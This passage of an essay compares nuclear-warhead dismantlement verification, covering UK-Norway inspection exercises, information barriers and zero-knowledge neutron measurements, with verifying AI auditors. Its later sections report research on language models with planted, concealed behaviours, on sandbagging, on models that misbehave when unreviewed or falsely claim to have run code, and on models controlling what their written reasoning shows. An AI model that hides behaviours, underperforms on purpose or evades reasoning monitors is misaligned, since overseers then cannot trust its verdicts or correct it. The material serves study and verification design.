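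The copies the partners tested in 2009 checked only for cobalt-60, which is easy to identify because it gives off two strong gamma rays at well-separated energies. Plutonium gives off many weaker ones, and telling plutonium-239 from plutonium-240 means separating gamma rays of similar energies. In the autumn of 2012 the partners took the machine to Dounreay, a licensed nuclear site in the north of Scotland, and measured plutonium samples of several hundred grams each, with a range of isotopic ratios, while inspectors from Euratom, the European nuclear authority, watched. The partners then changed the analysis to make it more accurate, and in 2014 they tested the new version on internationally recognised reference samples.

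By then the machine could confirm in a laboratory that an item contained plutonium and that its ratio of plutonium-239 to plutonium-240 exceeded an agreed threshold. It did not test mass, unlike the AVNG, the Russian-built instrument demonstrated at Sarov. The partners had meant to add a mass threshold, but a machine can only compare mass with a figure the host is willing to declare.

The tests on reference samples also let the partners estimate how often the machine would pass a bad sample or fail a good one. *The United Kingdom-Norway Initiative* (2015), Norway and the United Kingdom's report to the following review conference, omits these rates and gives more weight to the problem that an inspector cannot tell from laboratory error rates alone what a red light means in the field. As with an AI auditor's alarms, that also depends on what proportion of the items are bad, which laboratory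 staff know for their samples but an inspector at a dismantling plant does not.

The partners programmed the same calculation in two languages to find out which version an inspector could check more easily. One version is in Ada, which people can read fairly easily, but the inspector also has to trust the compiler that translates it. The other is in assembly code, which corresponds almost line for line to what the processor does, so it needs little translation but is much more laborious to read. As of 2015, the partners had not said which was better, and they still called the machine a research tool, with several obstacles to operational use.

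### Following a mock bomb

Managed access means letting people without security clearance into a sensitive site under agreed rules. The host decides where visitors may walk, what to cover up and who escorts them, and the inspectors try to negotiate enough freedom to do their job. The 2008 and 2009 exercises were rehearsals of managed access.

In the planners' fictional scenario, Torland has ten "Odin" bombs left and invites Luvania to watch it dismantle one. *NWS and NNWS* (Høibråten, 2011) describes the prop as a mock gravity bomb with a fictional yield of 30 kilotons. The inspectors toured the site in December 2008 and negotiated what they could do there. They asked to use the information barrier on the bare bomb before it went into a container. The hosts refused because they suspected a ploy, and the inspectors later admitted they had partly wanted a longer look at the bomb's shape.

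The dismantling itself took place in June 2009, over several days. The inspectors never saw the bomb opened, so they had to account for everything that went in and came out:

1. They swept the dismantling rooms with gamma-ray and neutron detectors, to make sure that the host had hidden nothing radioactive there, and put seals on the inside of the rooms.
2. The host brought in the bomb in a closed container, and the information barrier confirmed the declared material.
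3. Host staff took the bomb apart out of sight. Meanwhile the inspectors checked all the people and equipment that crossed the boundary.
4. When the containers came out, the information barrier tested the one that the host said held the pit. Ordinary detectors tested the others to show that they held nothing radioactive.
5. The inspectors sealed the pit's container and followed it to the next stage, and finally to a monitored store. They also swept the rooms again.

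If the rooms were clean at the start and the end, and only one radioactive container came out, the pit should be inside it. The partners used the information barrier four times, and the light was green each time.

The seals needed a mark that the host could not copy, so the inspectors stirred glitter into glue, dabbed it on each seal and photographed the random pattern. Later, in an office outside the secure area, they flicked between old and new photographs on their own computer, where any change would have been obvious. This worked well, but applying and checking so many seals took a lot of time. Some seals peeled off painted walls, and vehicles were almost impossible to seal. An employee who had not been briefed also pulled on a sealed door. The exercise's security cameras were imaginary, but the planners settled the matter by ruling that the footage would have shown what happened.

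On paper, Torland controlled its visitors closely. They gave up their phones and watches, went through a metal detector, and wrote on numbered notepads that the hosts collected and read. They could not bring tissues, even though several had bad colds, because tissues might have picked up traces of secret material. Torland supplied every instrument used inside the secure area, and its staff were to take all measurements while the inspectors watched.

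Cliff and colleagues report that in practice the two sides misunderstood each other and the inspectors took the measurements themselves. The inspectors sometimes outnumbered their escorts and worked unsupervised, so Torland lost control over what Luvania measured. Luvania relied on instruments it had never authenticated, because the planners had decided that both sides would only pretend to have done so.

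The inspectors nevertheless reported high confidence that the declared object had gone through the whole process, and the hosts reported high confidence that they had given away no secrets. The inspectors did not claim to know that the object was an Odin bomb, because their procedures could not solve the initialisation problem.

Their confidence is hard to evaluate because the planners had ruled out cheating, which meant that any high-confidence report was bound to be correct. Field Test 34, an American exercise in 1967, had included evasion, and the hosts altered an instrument to show a lower purity than the true one. Cliff and colleagues put the detection rate in that exercise at only 4 per cent. At that rate, a host who cheated twenty times would have a 56 per cent chance of being caught at least once, which the organisers thought was enough of a deterrent. But a host who needed to cheat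 only once would probably accept a 4 per cent risk.

### A stricter host

The Norwegian site was not a high-security one, so the partners held another exercise in December 2010 to find out how strict security would affect an inspection. It took place at an AWE site, in a low-security building that staff had fitted out with checkpoints and barriers. This time Britain played Torland and Norway played Luvania. According to NORSAR's *Research into Nuclear Disarmament* (2012), the planners told the British hosts to put security first, to behave as though they had no experience of inspections, and to respond to requests without volunteering anything.

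The Norwegians had one day to negotiate and one day for the visit. They expected a full briefing and building plans, which they could use to work out how a host might smuggle material away. The hosts handed over no maps, saying that the layout of the site was part of its protection. They also refused to allow satellite positioning, discuss transport, or say where they kept the bombs in the long term.

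The hosts did allow two visits to the building where a bomb would first arrive, each by up to four inspectors and lasting at most 75 minutes. They cited the safety rules for explosives and radiation, which was a true reason, but small groups were also easier to watch. The two sides then discovered that they had meant different things by "facility". The Norwegians meant the room with the container in it, while the hosts meant the whole building, including the area where visitors changed into protective clothing, so changing used up much of the 75 minutes. Inside, the inspectors had to keep to marked walkways, away from the walls and the container, although one could approach the container to check its seal.

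According to the UK-Norway Initiative's *Further Research into Managed Access of Inspectors*, the Norwegian inspectors wanted to see all ten bombs, record the background radiation in the building and take enough dimensions to place the detector properly. They also asked what the container was made of, because its walls would absorb some of the gamma rays. The hosts would not describe the container, put tight limits on dimensions, and worried that even the background radiation might reveal something about their work, though they offered to discuss these points in joint technical talks. Without the answers, the inspectors could not judge whether the detector would work or whether the host could fool it. They left with a general idea of the building, but no list of routes by which material might leave and no clear view of how the building fitted into the rest of the dismantling process.

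Only the choice of seals resembled the Los Alamos procedure during the visit. Torland laid out a batch of a type that both sides had agreed on, and the Norwegians picked two sets at random. They took one away for destructive testing. A host carried the other to the container in a clear plastic bag, which an inspector was supposed to keep in sight. The random choice worked as intended, but both sides lost sight of the seals more than once on the way. Someone could therefore have swapped them after the draw, even though the trip was short and supervised and everyone knew that its purpose was to maintain custody.

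| | June 2009 | December 2010 |
|---|---|---|
| Host | Norway | Britain |
| Inspector | Britain | Norway |
| Host's brief | Cooperate with the inspectors | Put security first and volunteer nothing |
| Inspectors' task | Follow one bomb from arrival to storage | Learn the building and plan later monitoring |
| Who supplied the instruments | Host | Host |
| Who operated them | Host staff by agreement, inspectors in practice | Host staff |
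| Inspectors' confidence | High | Low |

The partners concluded that a helpful host raises the inspectors' confidence. That is plausible, but the two exercises differ in too many other ways to prove it. The Norwegians had a shorter visit, a different task and less information, and any of these could have lowered their confidence even if the host had behaved the same way. The comparison does show that inspectors can have low confidence when nobody has done anything wrong. Torland was honest in both exercises, but its inspectors in 2010 could not say so with any conviction.

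### Trust and confidence

The partners could not tell from these three exercises how inspectors gain or lose confidence when they can see so little, how to measure that confidence, or how much would be enough. Delegates from twelve states without nuclear weapons and from the United States raised the same questions at a London workshop in December 2011. They also warned that people from other cultures might have acted out the same scenario differently. According to the UK-Norway Initiative's report on the workshop, the delegates attributed some of the partnership's success to the Norwegians' excellent English.

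From 2013 the partners and King's College London ran inspection exercises for students that included a study of trust. The researchers define confidence as what a person knows to be true on the evidence, and trust as what a person believes about someone else's intentions. Either can exist without the other, so a state that distrusts its neighbour can still be sure that it would catch any cheating. Norway and Britain wanted verification to produce high confidence however little the parties trusted each other.

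Six exercises had taken place by April 2015, with students from universities in Egypt, Germany, Russia, South Africa, Britain and the United States. Each began with lectures and a mission briefing on the treaty, the rules of access and each side's rights, so that confusion about the game would not distort the results. The researchers then controlled the technical information relevant to confidence and the human factors relevant to trust, and recorded how these affected the students' verdict on the inspection. They collected data through questionnaires, interviews, focus groups, observation and comments made during play.

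When the two governments reported to the review conference that month, King's College London was still analysing the data, and their own observations came from the earlier exercises. Inspectors grew more confident when they had isolated the bomb and kept custody of it, when they understood the routine work around it, and when the host went out of its way to help. They grew less confident when the host gave vague or inconsistent information. Norway and the United Kingdom also warned that inspectors who become familiar with the host can mistake the trust they have built for confidence in the process. They had reason to worry, because the two teams in the 2009 exercise had become friendlier as the week went on.

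Unlike a single large rehearsal, student exercises can separate the effect of evidence on a verdict from the effect of friendliness. They are a weaker guide to what governments would do, because a student's wrong verdict does not endanger a country.

After 2015 the partnership continued on a modest scale. Reistad (2016), in *Disarmament Verification*, counted eight student exercises and reported that Britain and Norway were considering a small group with more members, while also supporting the wider International Partnership for Nuclear Disarmament Verification. Reistad, who had worked on the project, still considered the field scientifically unexplored, with few laboratories involved and few approaches tried. Later conference papers on the instrument are mostly Norwegian. The partners had published its algorithm, and Reistad, Syed and colleagues (2019) examined it with a University of Oslo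 physicist in *Investigating the method of UK - Norway initiative Information Barrier*. Syed, Hustveit and colleagues (2021), in *Testing And Verifying Information Barrier Methodology On Spent Fuel Assemblies*, then tried the method on used reactor fuel, a source of plutonium that a state without nuclear weapons may lawfully keep.

### Inside a developer's offices

An AI auditor that examines a developer's files on site would also be a visitor under managed access. The British and Norwegian experience is most relevant to what happens before the auditor starts work.

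Inspectors can confirm only what the host has declared, and the declaration also limits what engineers can build. A mass threshold could not be set without a declared mass. Similarly, no one can write a test for whether a training run stayed under a limit until the developer agrees to declare its runs and how it counts the computation in them. Negotiators should therefore settle the declaration before anyone designs the auditor. If the engineers go first, they will build a machine that checks whatever is easy to check, which is the fault the Norwegian reviewers found in the British studies.

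The missing site plans are an even closer parallel. For a developer, the equivalent would be an account of where it keeps its training data, logs and models, and which systems supply which. An auditor that receives one folder may read every file in it correctly and still be misled, just as a working radiation detector may give a correct reading in a building that the host has arranged to deceive it. Developers will resist handing over such a map for the same reason as Torland, because it would show a thief where to look. An AI auditor has an advantage over the Norwegian team, because it can read the map inside the protected machine and its operators can erase its memory afterwards. But the people who choose the auditor's questions are outside that machine. In 2010 the planning failed before anyone took a measurement, and people who don't know how a company is organised will have the same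 trouble deciding what to ask.

Norway and the United Kingdom suggest narrowing the disagreement by asking why each piece of information is secret. A warhead's design can never be shared safely, but a host can disclose how it guards a building and then change the arrangements. Similarly, an AI developer could show inspectors how its systems connect and then move or rename the sensitive ones, but it could not undo the disclosure of its model weights.

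The advice for hosts is harder to apply. Norway and the United Kingdom warned in 2010 that answers that are harmless individually can reveal a secret when an inspector combines them. They suggested that a host agree to requests only "in principle" until it has seen them all. A developer could do this if both sides signed a plan in advance. This would not work with a design like Rowstron's Agentic Witnessing, in which the inspector's agent chooses each question after hearing the last answer, so there is never a complete list to review. A cap on the number of questions limits how much can leak, but the agent could still direct its questions at any secret.

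Hosts will also have reasons for refusal that are both genuine and convenient. Torland had explosives regulations, and a developer has its customers' privacy, its contracts and the need to keep its service running. Cliff and colleagues note that a cynical host could use safety rules to keep inspectors out of places it wants to hide. An inspector who first hears such a reason on the day of the visit has no good way to judge it, so the parties need to go through the rules beforehand, with the developer's regulators if necessary.

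The partners' firmest conclusion was that a cooperative host helps greatly, but only agreed, unambiguous procedures protect either side if the other changes its behaviour. Particular mishaps support this better than the contrast between the friendly and the strict exercise does. The Norwegians lost part of their visit because of a disagreement over the word "facility", and Torland lost control of its measurements, in an exercise full of goodwill, because of a misunderstanding over who would hold the detector. Terms that an AI audit agreement might use, such as "model", "release" and "training run", are at least as open to dispute as "facility".

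Software would prevent some of these mishaps, since a program that follows a signed plan runs the same way whether the developer is friendly or hostile, and does not pick up the wrong instrument. It would help less with the employee who pulls on the wrong door. Norway and Britain found that on-the-spot conversations about unforeseen issues were useful and built trust, so an automated audit would still need people on both sides who could sort out a broken log or a renamed server. Preparation would also take time. Weapons plants would have to change their working procedures to admit inspectors, and might need their regulators' consent for each change. A developer would have to change its record-keeping long before the first audit so that the logs the auditor needs exist.

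## Checking a trained model rather than an instrument

Both sides have to approve an AI auditor before it reads anything. Weapons laboratories worked out how two rivals might approve a radiation detector, which engineers design part by part. The developers of an AI model instead choose its structure and training data, and training then sets its billions of weights, or parameters. Some of the nuclear design rules therefore fit an AI model better than others.

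### The design rules applied to a neural network

Unlike a detector, a trained model can be copied exactly. The ten copies in the Los Alamos procedure are separate objects, and the host may have rigged only one of them, so the inspector has to choose at random and may miss it. With a model file, the inspector can confirm that each copy is identical by comparing its hash with that of the copy it tested at home. Random selection is still useful for the computers that run the model. However, matching hashes don't rule out a fault planted in the original, which every copy would share.

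The rule that a machine should hold nothing secret once the power is off also applies to AI auditors. An auditor's parameters stay fixed while it works, and its operators can erase the temporary memory that holds what it has read. Unlike a nuclear inspector, someone inspecting an AI developer can therefore keep testing the same auditor model at home after the audit, though not on the host's files. The exception is a model trained further on secret examples, because it may have memorised some of them.

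The table applies the main principles that MacArthur and colleagues list for detectors.

| Rule for detectors | Can a trained model meet it? |
|---|---|
| Identical copies, so that the inspector can test one and use another | Yes, and hashes can check all of them |
| Nothing secret at rest | Yes, if nobody trained it on secrets |
| Seals that show tampering | Yes, since any change to the file changes its hash |
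| Failures that release nothing | Yes, if fixed code controls the output |
| Documents good enough to build another | Rarely, since most developers of open-weight models publish the weights but not the training data |
| Separate modules that each do one job | Partly, since engineers can surround the model with ordinary code but can't divide the network itself this way |
| Only the functions the job needs | No |
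| No black boxes | No |

*Warhead Verification with Neutron Beams and an Analog Information Barrier* (Kowitt, Moore and colleagues, 2026) describes a barrier built from about 500 ordinary electrical components, such as resistors and single transistors, with no digital chip and no program. Kowitt and colleagues avoided digital electronics because current inspection techniques can't rule out undeclared logic among the millions of transistors in a modern chip. An inspector can X-ray every component of their barrier or break it open. The barrier counts the neutrons that arrive within agreed intervals after each pulse from a neutron source, blocks the rest, and shows the total on a row of lights. The raw signal, which might contain secret information, passes through only 15 of the components. In tests, the device distinguished plates of highly enriched uranium from plates of depleted uranium.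 Kowitt and colleagues haven't yet worked out how to authenticate the neutron detector, the cables or the neutron generator.

An AI auditor is useful for the opposite reason: it can make sense of a log or a program that nobody described to it beforehand. The same ability lets it notice things that neither side asked about. An article in War on the Rocks argues that better AI analysis raises both the chance of detecting a violation and the amount an inspector can infer about everything else. Engineers can't remove the unwanted abilities and keep the wanted one. They can only restrict the model's output, so the designs for AI auditors limit it to a few permitted answers.

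An inspector can print out all eight billion parameters of a small open-weight model exactly, whereas seeing the transistors in a chip takes an electron microscope, and the inspector can still miss some. But the rule against black boxes fails for the model, because nobody can show from its parameters that it has no hidden behaviour, such as approving any file that contains a certain phrase.

*AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) compares checking a trained model with verifying the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles. The treaty banned the Soviet SS-20 but allowed the SS-25, which looked identical from outside, and inspectors told them apart by measuring neutrons. Trained experts can independently check such a reading against an objective standard. But researchers who study what the parts of a neural network do cannot yet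 offer evidence that AI experts in general would accept as conclusive.

### Searching for planted behaviour

Even without a proof, inspectors can search a model for hidden behaviours. Researchers measure how well this works by planting a behaviour in a model and giving the model to an investigator who does not know what they planted.

In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) made 56 such models from Llama 3.3 70B, an open-weight model. Each has one of 14 behaviours, such as a slight preference for Russia's interests in policy discussions, or a habit of giving only positive feedback to researchers at the AI developer Anthropic. Further training taught the models not to reveal the behaviour when asked. The investigator was an AI agent that could chat with the model and, in most of the trials, use one additional tool. It then submitted ten guesses and succeeded if any was right.

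With chat alone, the agent succeeded 35.5 per cent of the time. The best tool, which had another model write varied text fragments for the target to continue, raised that to 58 per cent. How the researchers trained the target mattered just as much. When they planted the behaviour through sample conversations and used the stronger of two methods to suppress admissions, the average success rate was 22.2 per cent, and nine of the twelve tools did worse than chat alone. Tools that read the model's internal activity helped somewhat on the easiest group of models and slightly hurt results on the hardest.

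A better investigator would probably find more, since this one ran on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from 2025. But ten guesses is generous, and Sheshadri and colleagues think behaviours planted like this may be easier to find than ones that arise more diffusely. A state that wanted to corrupt an auditor would also take more care than a research team that had to make 56 models.

The most worrying hidden behaviour in an AI auditor is sandbagging, or deliberate underperformance, where the model could spot violations but doesn't. Sheshadri and colleagues cite *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025) as evidence that investigators could not identify such models just by questioning them. Human teams did better in an earlier game, in which three of four found a hidden objective.

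Retraining a model may reveal more than questioning it. In *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026) made five models that behaved well unless their instructions indicated that nobody would review the answers. When the instructions did, one model, for example, stopped warning users of obvious dangers, and another stopped pointing out flaws in users' reasoning. Five control models had no such condition. Ten standard methods of eliciting bad behaviour produced it at indistinguishable rates in the two groups.

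The researchers then trained a copy of each model on 450 open examples of the bad behaviour, but let the training change only a small, randomly chosen share of the parameters. When that share was 5 per cent, the models that already had the hidden behaviour showed it more strongly than the controls. If the training could change every parameter, all the models learned the behaviour and the difference disappeared, and if it could change too few, none learned anything.

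The method also worked on a fault that nobody had planted. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a Chinese open-weight model, sometimes produces false claims to have run code. Training 5 per cent of its parameters brought out 64 per cent as much of this behaviour as training all of them. The 5 per cent training brought out neither of two behaviours that an earlier large search had not found in the model, lashing out in anger and recommending hard drugs.

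This method suits an inspector rather well because it needs examples of the behaviour but not the signal that triggers it. An inspector can easily guess that a rigged auditor would pass violations, but would find it very hard to guess the signal. The method also needs permission to retrain copies of the model, which an open-weight licence usually gives. However, Kane, Jiao and colleagues have not compared it with other methods in a realistic audit. One of their five behaviours, leaving a list of tasks unfinished, proved hard to teach even to the model that already had it. The result also depends on a control, either a similar model that both sides believe is clean or a behaviour that neither expects to find.

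### A neural network trained to recognise warheads

If the two sides trained the model together, they would at least know what went into it. Lyu, Lyu and colleagues (2025), at the China Institute of Atomic Energy, proposed this for verifying nuclear warheads in *Verification Technical Scheme for Deep Learning Algorithm*. They wanted a neural network to replace the reference warhead, which raises the initialisation problem and may leak secrets.

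The host sets the item in front of a neutron source. The source emits neutrons too slow to split much uranium-238, so most of the signal comes from uranium-235, the isotope a bomb needs. Neutrons from the splitting atoms pass through a polyethylene wall with 400 holes. The host has plugged 60 per cent of the holes in a random pattern that the inspector never learns. A grid of 1,024 bubble detectors stands behind the wall. The detectors contain no electronics, and neutrons leave visible bubbles in them. Without the wall, the counts would show the round outline of the warhead. The network takes the scrambled counts and returns 1 for a real warhead or 0 for a fake.

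So far all of this exists only in simulation. Lyu and colleagues modelled a simplified warhead from the open literature, containing 12 kilograms of weapons-grade uranium, and other designs that they could not publish. To make fakes, they cut the share of uranium-235 from 96 to 49 per cent or removed 4 kilograms of the uranium, and the simulated detectors then counted markedly fewer neutrons. They report that the network can tell real from fake but give no accuracy figure. The Star's *China unveils world's first AI nuke inspector* (2025), a reprinted South China Morning Post story, credits the network with extremely high accuracy, also without a number.

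Lyu and colleagues also tested the network on loose pieces of uranium with the same mass and enrichment as the warhead's. They wanted the network to accept these pieces, as a sign that it was ignoring the secret design. The network therefore checks whether an item contains enough highly enriched uranium for a chain reaction, not whether it is a real warhead. This is an attribute test, and a host could pass it with suitable pieces of uranium and keep the warhead.

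The scheme relies on repeated rounds to expose cheats. In the puzzle that inspired it, a cheat has an even chance of surviving each round, so 16 rounds reduce the odds to 1 in 65,536. But that calculation holds only if the rounds are independent, and a decoy that the network mistakes for a warhead in the first round will probably fool it in the sixteenth. Extra rounds may also harm the host, because the inspector, who feeds the counts into the network, collects another scrambled picture of the same item each time, with a different pattern of holes. Averaging many such pictures could recover the outline, a risk that Lyu and colleagues do not discuss. Kowitt and colleagues, who cite the Chinese proposal, object more broadly that this family of measurements produces data too rich for anyone to prove that they contain nothing sensitive.

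Lyu and colleagues criticise existing information barriers for the risk of back doors in the electronics. Their detectors avoid this risk, but the network still runs on a computer. To reassure both sides about the network, they propose that the host and inspector jointly run the simulations, train the program and seal it. This would help a lot with a small network that has one job. But realistic training requires realistic warhead designs, and the network may retain traces of them, which would make the sealed program itself a secret. The Star reports that the researchers still have to convince China's military leaders that the system won't leak secrets, and then persuade other countries, above all the United States, to give up older methods.

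Two rival states are unlikely to train a large language model together from scratch. They would more probably jointly fine-tune an existing open-weight model for the audit, and this training might not remove a behaviour that someone had planted earlier.

### How often the auditor is wrong

An honest auditor also makes mistakes, and standard test scores can understate how many, because they often come from a single try at each question. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that people find easy, arranged in families of four close variants. One question shows a picture and asks how many of the coffee mugs at the front have no steam rising from them. The best five models answered 96 to 98 per cent correctly on a single try. When they had to answer every variant correctly on every repeat, their average fell to 86 per cent, and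 one of the other models scored only 19 per cent.

For the best models, the fall is close to what unrelated mistakes would produce. A model that is right 97 per cent of the time would then get four answers in a row right about 89 per cent of the time (0.97⁴). The top five also got at least one answer right in every family, so their mistakes seem to be intermittent. Such errors are better for an inspector than fixed ones, because asking again in different words and taking the majority answer removes most of them. With three tries, an error rate of 3 per cent would fall to about 0.3 per cent.

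Nearly three-quarters of the wrong answers involved reading images, so an auditor that reads text and code should do better than one that interprets photographs of a server room. However, nobody wrote these questions to conceal a violation.

Repetition helps less when the question calls for judgement. In Rowstron's experiment, an AI auditor changed more than a quarter of the verdicts that should have stayed the same between runs. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether models could pick the better of two AI safety research proposals. The best model agreed with the experts on 60 per cent of 92 pairs, against an estimated 77 per cent for people. Guessing would score 50, and the random error on so few pairs is about five points, so the best model did barely better than guessing. When Sarah Wang reran the test on newer models in November 2026, two scored near chance and OpenAI's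 GPT-6.2 Astra scored below it. *Auditors Struggle to Catch Sabotage In End-to-End Transcripts of AI Safety Research* (Shenoy, Zang and colleagues, 2026) reports scores for spotting sabotaged safety research of 0.59 for human auditors and 0.74 for the best AI model, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Negotiators should keep questions like these out of an auditor's plan, or treat its answer only as a reason to send a person.

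Reading the steps an auditor took to reach a verdict might expose a bad verdict. Many models write out intermediate steps before they answer, and Rowstron's system keeps the auditor's steps in an encrypted log. But the UK AI Security Institute reported in December 2026 that this check is weakening. Newer models solve more hard problems without writing out the steps, and they are better at controlling what their written reasoning shows when asked to. The institute adds that no other method can fully replace the check yet.

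The parties could also require the auditor to record the exact file and line behind each alarm, which a cleared person could look up without relying on the model's reasoning. This check would not catch files the auditor wrongly passes, because it records no line for them.

### Open, closed or several models

Most designs for AI auditors assume an open-weight model, which both sides can test and a dishonest host can rehearse against.

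A closed model, whose weights only the inspector holds, would prevent the rehearsal. But the host would then be letting a model it can't inspect read its secrets. The inspector could have trained the model to misuse the permitted answers, for example by raising a false alarm whenever the host uses a particular training technique. The alarm would be overturned on appeal, but by then the inspector would know that the host uses the technique. A company facing its own regulator might accept such a small leak, but a state guarding its best models from a rival probably would not.

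Delaying the audit could give an open model some of the advantage of a closed one. Suppose the host hands over hashes of its records now, and the inspector audits the records a year later with an open-weight model released in the meantime. Both sides can test the model before they use it, but the host could not have rehearsed against it when it created the records. This method is too slow for violations that do immediate harm, and some disguises that fool today's models will also fool next year's.

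The parties could also use a panel of, say, five models from developers in five countries, with fixed code that releases only the majority verdict. A single model that secretly served the inspector could then change the result only when the other four were evenly split, so a host might accept even closed models on the panel. Controlling every verdict would require corrupting three of the five.

As with a vote of three, the gain in accuracy depends on how often the models miss the same violations. Suppose again that each model misses one violation in five. If their misses are unrelated, a majority vote of the five will miss about 6 per cent. If half of each model's misses are violations that all five miss, the vote will miss about 11 per cent. Some overlap is likely, because Kelly and colleagues found easy questions that models from several companies got wrong, and a host that rehearsed against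 a panel of open models would look for violations they all miss. A panel also requires approval of five models.

### Approving the next version

Arms-control procedures can stay in use for decades. Andersson Sundén and colleagues observe that the 1997 chemical weapons inspection rules still largely apply because the weapons have changed little.

In principle an approved AI auditor could last as long, since a file does not wear out. But within a year or two it will have to examine file formats and training methods that did not exist when its developers trained it. The host will also have had longer to look for its weaknesses, and the host's own models may by then be much more capable than the auditor.

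Replacing the auditor means repeating the checks, even when its developer calls the change minor. Kane, Jiao and colleagues used only 100 training steps by default, and changing a twentieth of the parameters was enough to make a model show a hidden behaviour openly. The new version may not be better for the job either, judging by the newer models' scores on TASTE.

The parties could therefore negotiate a procedure for approving models and expect to use it often. The old auditor and its proposed successor would both run on the agreed test cases and on old records inside the protected machine, and people would examine only the cases where their results differed. Meanwhile, each side would have a fixed period to search the successor for hidden behaviour. The comparison might take days, but the search would take longer. If approval took six months and models were replaced every 6 to 24 months,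 the auditor in service would often be a generation behind.

A host with something to hide could keep an ageing auditor by refusing to sign off on its replacement. One remedy is to let a successor that passes the agreed tests enter service automatically, unless the objecting side produces a case that the new model gets wrong and the old one gets right.

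## Measurements that never record the secret

An information barrier takes in secret data and must then keep it hidden, as must the protected machine that houses an AI auditor. Physicists have also designed inspections in which no instrument ever records the secret, so there is nothing to hide afterwards. They took the idea from zero-knowledge proofs in cryptography, which convince someone that a statement is true without revealing anything else.

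### Two cups of marbles

In a talk at Los Alamos, *A Zero-Knowledge Protocol for Nuclear Warhead Verification*, Glaser and Goldston (2015) introduce the idea with a game. Peggy has two cups holding the same number of marbles and wants to prove this to Victor without telling him the number.

Suppose each cup holds 30 marbles. Peggy prepares two buckets in private and puts 70 marbles in each. Victor decides which cup goes into which bucket, Peggy pours, and Victor counts 100 marbles in each bucket. They agreed on 100 beforehand, so he learns nothing about the cups from the count that he could not have predicted.

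If Peggy cheats with cups that hold 30 and 20 marbles, she has to put 70 in one bucket and 80 in the other and hope that Victor pairs them as she planned. Half the time he doesn't, and he counts 110 and 90. With fresh buckets each time, her chance of passing five rounds is (1/2)⁵, or about 3 per cent. When Victor catches her, he also learns part of the secret, because he can tell from the counts that her cups differ by ten.

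Princeton's Alexander Glaser and Robert Goldston had been working on a warhead version since 2012 with Boaz Barak, a computer scientist then at Microsoft. Their first attempt, *A New Approach to Nuclear Warhead Verification Using a Zero-Knowledge Protocol*, proposed detectors that start at a random number from 0 to 7 and count up, returning to 0 after 7. A detector that starts at 5 and registers 4 more shows 1. Each reading looks random, and only the difference between two identically prepared detectors is informative. The scheme needed a type of detector that existed only in theory, and the team's later versions used a fixed total, as in the game with 100 marbles.

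### Preloaded detectors

Glaser, Barak and Goldston (2014), in *A zero-knowledge protocol for nuclear warhead verification*, replaced the marbles with neutrons. A beam of fast neutrons passes through the warhead and hits an array of detectors. Denser or thicker parts stop more neutrons, so the counts would normally form a radiograph, much like a medical X-ray, and give away the design. The protocol, which Glaser, Barak and Goldston, in *Toward a Secure Inspection System for Nuclear Warhead Verification Without Information Barrier*, had set out in detail in 2013, works like this:

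1. The two sides agree on a number, N_max, which is the count a detector would reach with nothing in the beam.
2. The inspector announces how the containers should face the beam and which detector positions to measure.
3. The host knows the design, so it can work out the count, N_exp, that a genuine warhead will produce at each position. In private, it exposes each detector to neutrons until the detector already holds the difference, N_pre.
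4. The host brings the detectors in pairs, in opaque covers. For each pair, the inspector chooses which detector goes behind the reference warhead and which goes behind the item under inspection.
5. The beam runs for the agreed exposure, and both sides read the detectors.

For a genuine item, every detector should then show the same total:

N_pre + N_exp = N_max

The preload is the radiograph's complement, large where the warhead blocks many neutrons and small where it blocks few. Added together, they give the inspector a flat image.

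The random variation in the counts must also reveal nothing about the warhead. Neutrons arrive at random, so a count that averages N follows a Poisson distribution, with a standard deviation of √N. The sum of two independent Poisson counts is also a Poisson count, so at N_max = 5,000 every reading has a standard deviation of √5,000, or about 71, whatever the warhead looks like.

That works only if the preload varies too. If a genuine warhead lets 2,000 neutrons register at some position and the host sets the preload to exactly 3,000 every time, only the warhead's 2,000 counts would vary. The standard deviation would be about 45, instead of the 71 expected if all 5,000 counts varied, and after enough readings the inspector could infer the 2,000 from that variation. The host therefore has to make each preload with real neutrons, so that it varies randomly around 3,000.

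A fake would break the cancellation. If lead replaced a denser metal and let 2,300 neutrons register at that position, the total would be 5,300, more than four standard deviations too high. In 2013, Glaser and colleagues simulated replacing tungsten with lead in the British Test Object, a set of concentric shells used to calibrate imaging systems. They set N_max at 1,000 and chose a test that wrongly failed 5 per cent of genuine items, which the parties would then measure again. Readings from 60 to 65 detectors were enough to cut the chance of passing the fake below 1 per cent.

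The proposed instruments are bubble detectors, which the later Chinese scheme also uses. Each is a glass tube of gel containing tiny droplets of liquid heated past its boiling point. A fast neutron that hits a droplet can turn it into a bubble. The bubbles stay, so a preloaded tube keeps its count. High pressure turns them back into droplets. Kütt and Glaser's detector reduced the problem of trusting a chip by using a 1970s processor. Bubble detectors avoid that problem during the measurement because they need no chip to record neutrons.

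### The Princeton experiment

In *A physical zero-knowledge object-comparison system for nuclear warhead verification* (2016), Philippe, Goldston and colleagues tested the protocol with real neutrons. Their stand-in for a warhead was a pattern of two-inch aluminium and steel cubes under a black aluminium hood, with a row of seven bubble detectors behind it. They added up ten exposures of about four minutes each, which gave an N_max of 1,191.

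The table compares five items with the reference pattern. The last column shows how often a genuine item would, by chance, differ from N_max at least as much as the tested item did.

| Item under the hood | Chance of such a result from a genuine item |
|---|---|
| Same pattern as the reference | 47% |
| Pattern reversed from left to right | less than one in a trillion |
| One steel cube added | less than one in a trillion |
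| One steel cube removed | less than one in a trillion |
| One steel cube replaced with aluminium | 1.3% |

The identical pattern passed, and the test easily exposed three of the fakes. An inspector who rejected only results with less than a 1 per cent chance of coming from a genuine item would have narrowly accepted the fourth. Longer exposures would help, because a fake's effect grows in proportion to the bubble count, while random variation grows only with the square root of the count. Four times as many bubbles would double the number of standard deviations between fake and genuine.

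For the cancellation to work, the team had to measure and correct for a 3.7 per cent difference in sensitivity between the detectors and for bubbles hidden behind others in the photographs. The experiment used one orientation, one neutron energy and no nuclear material.

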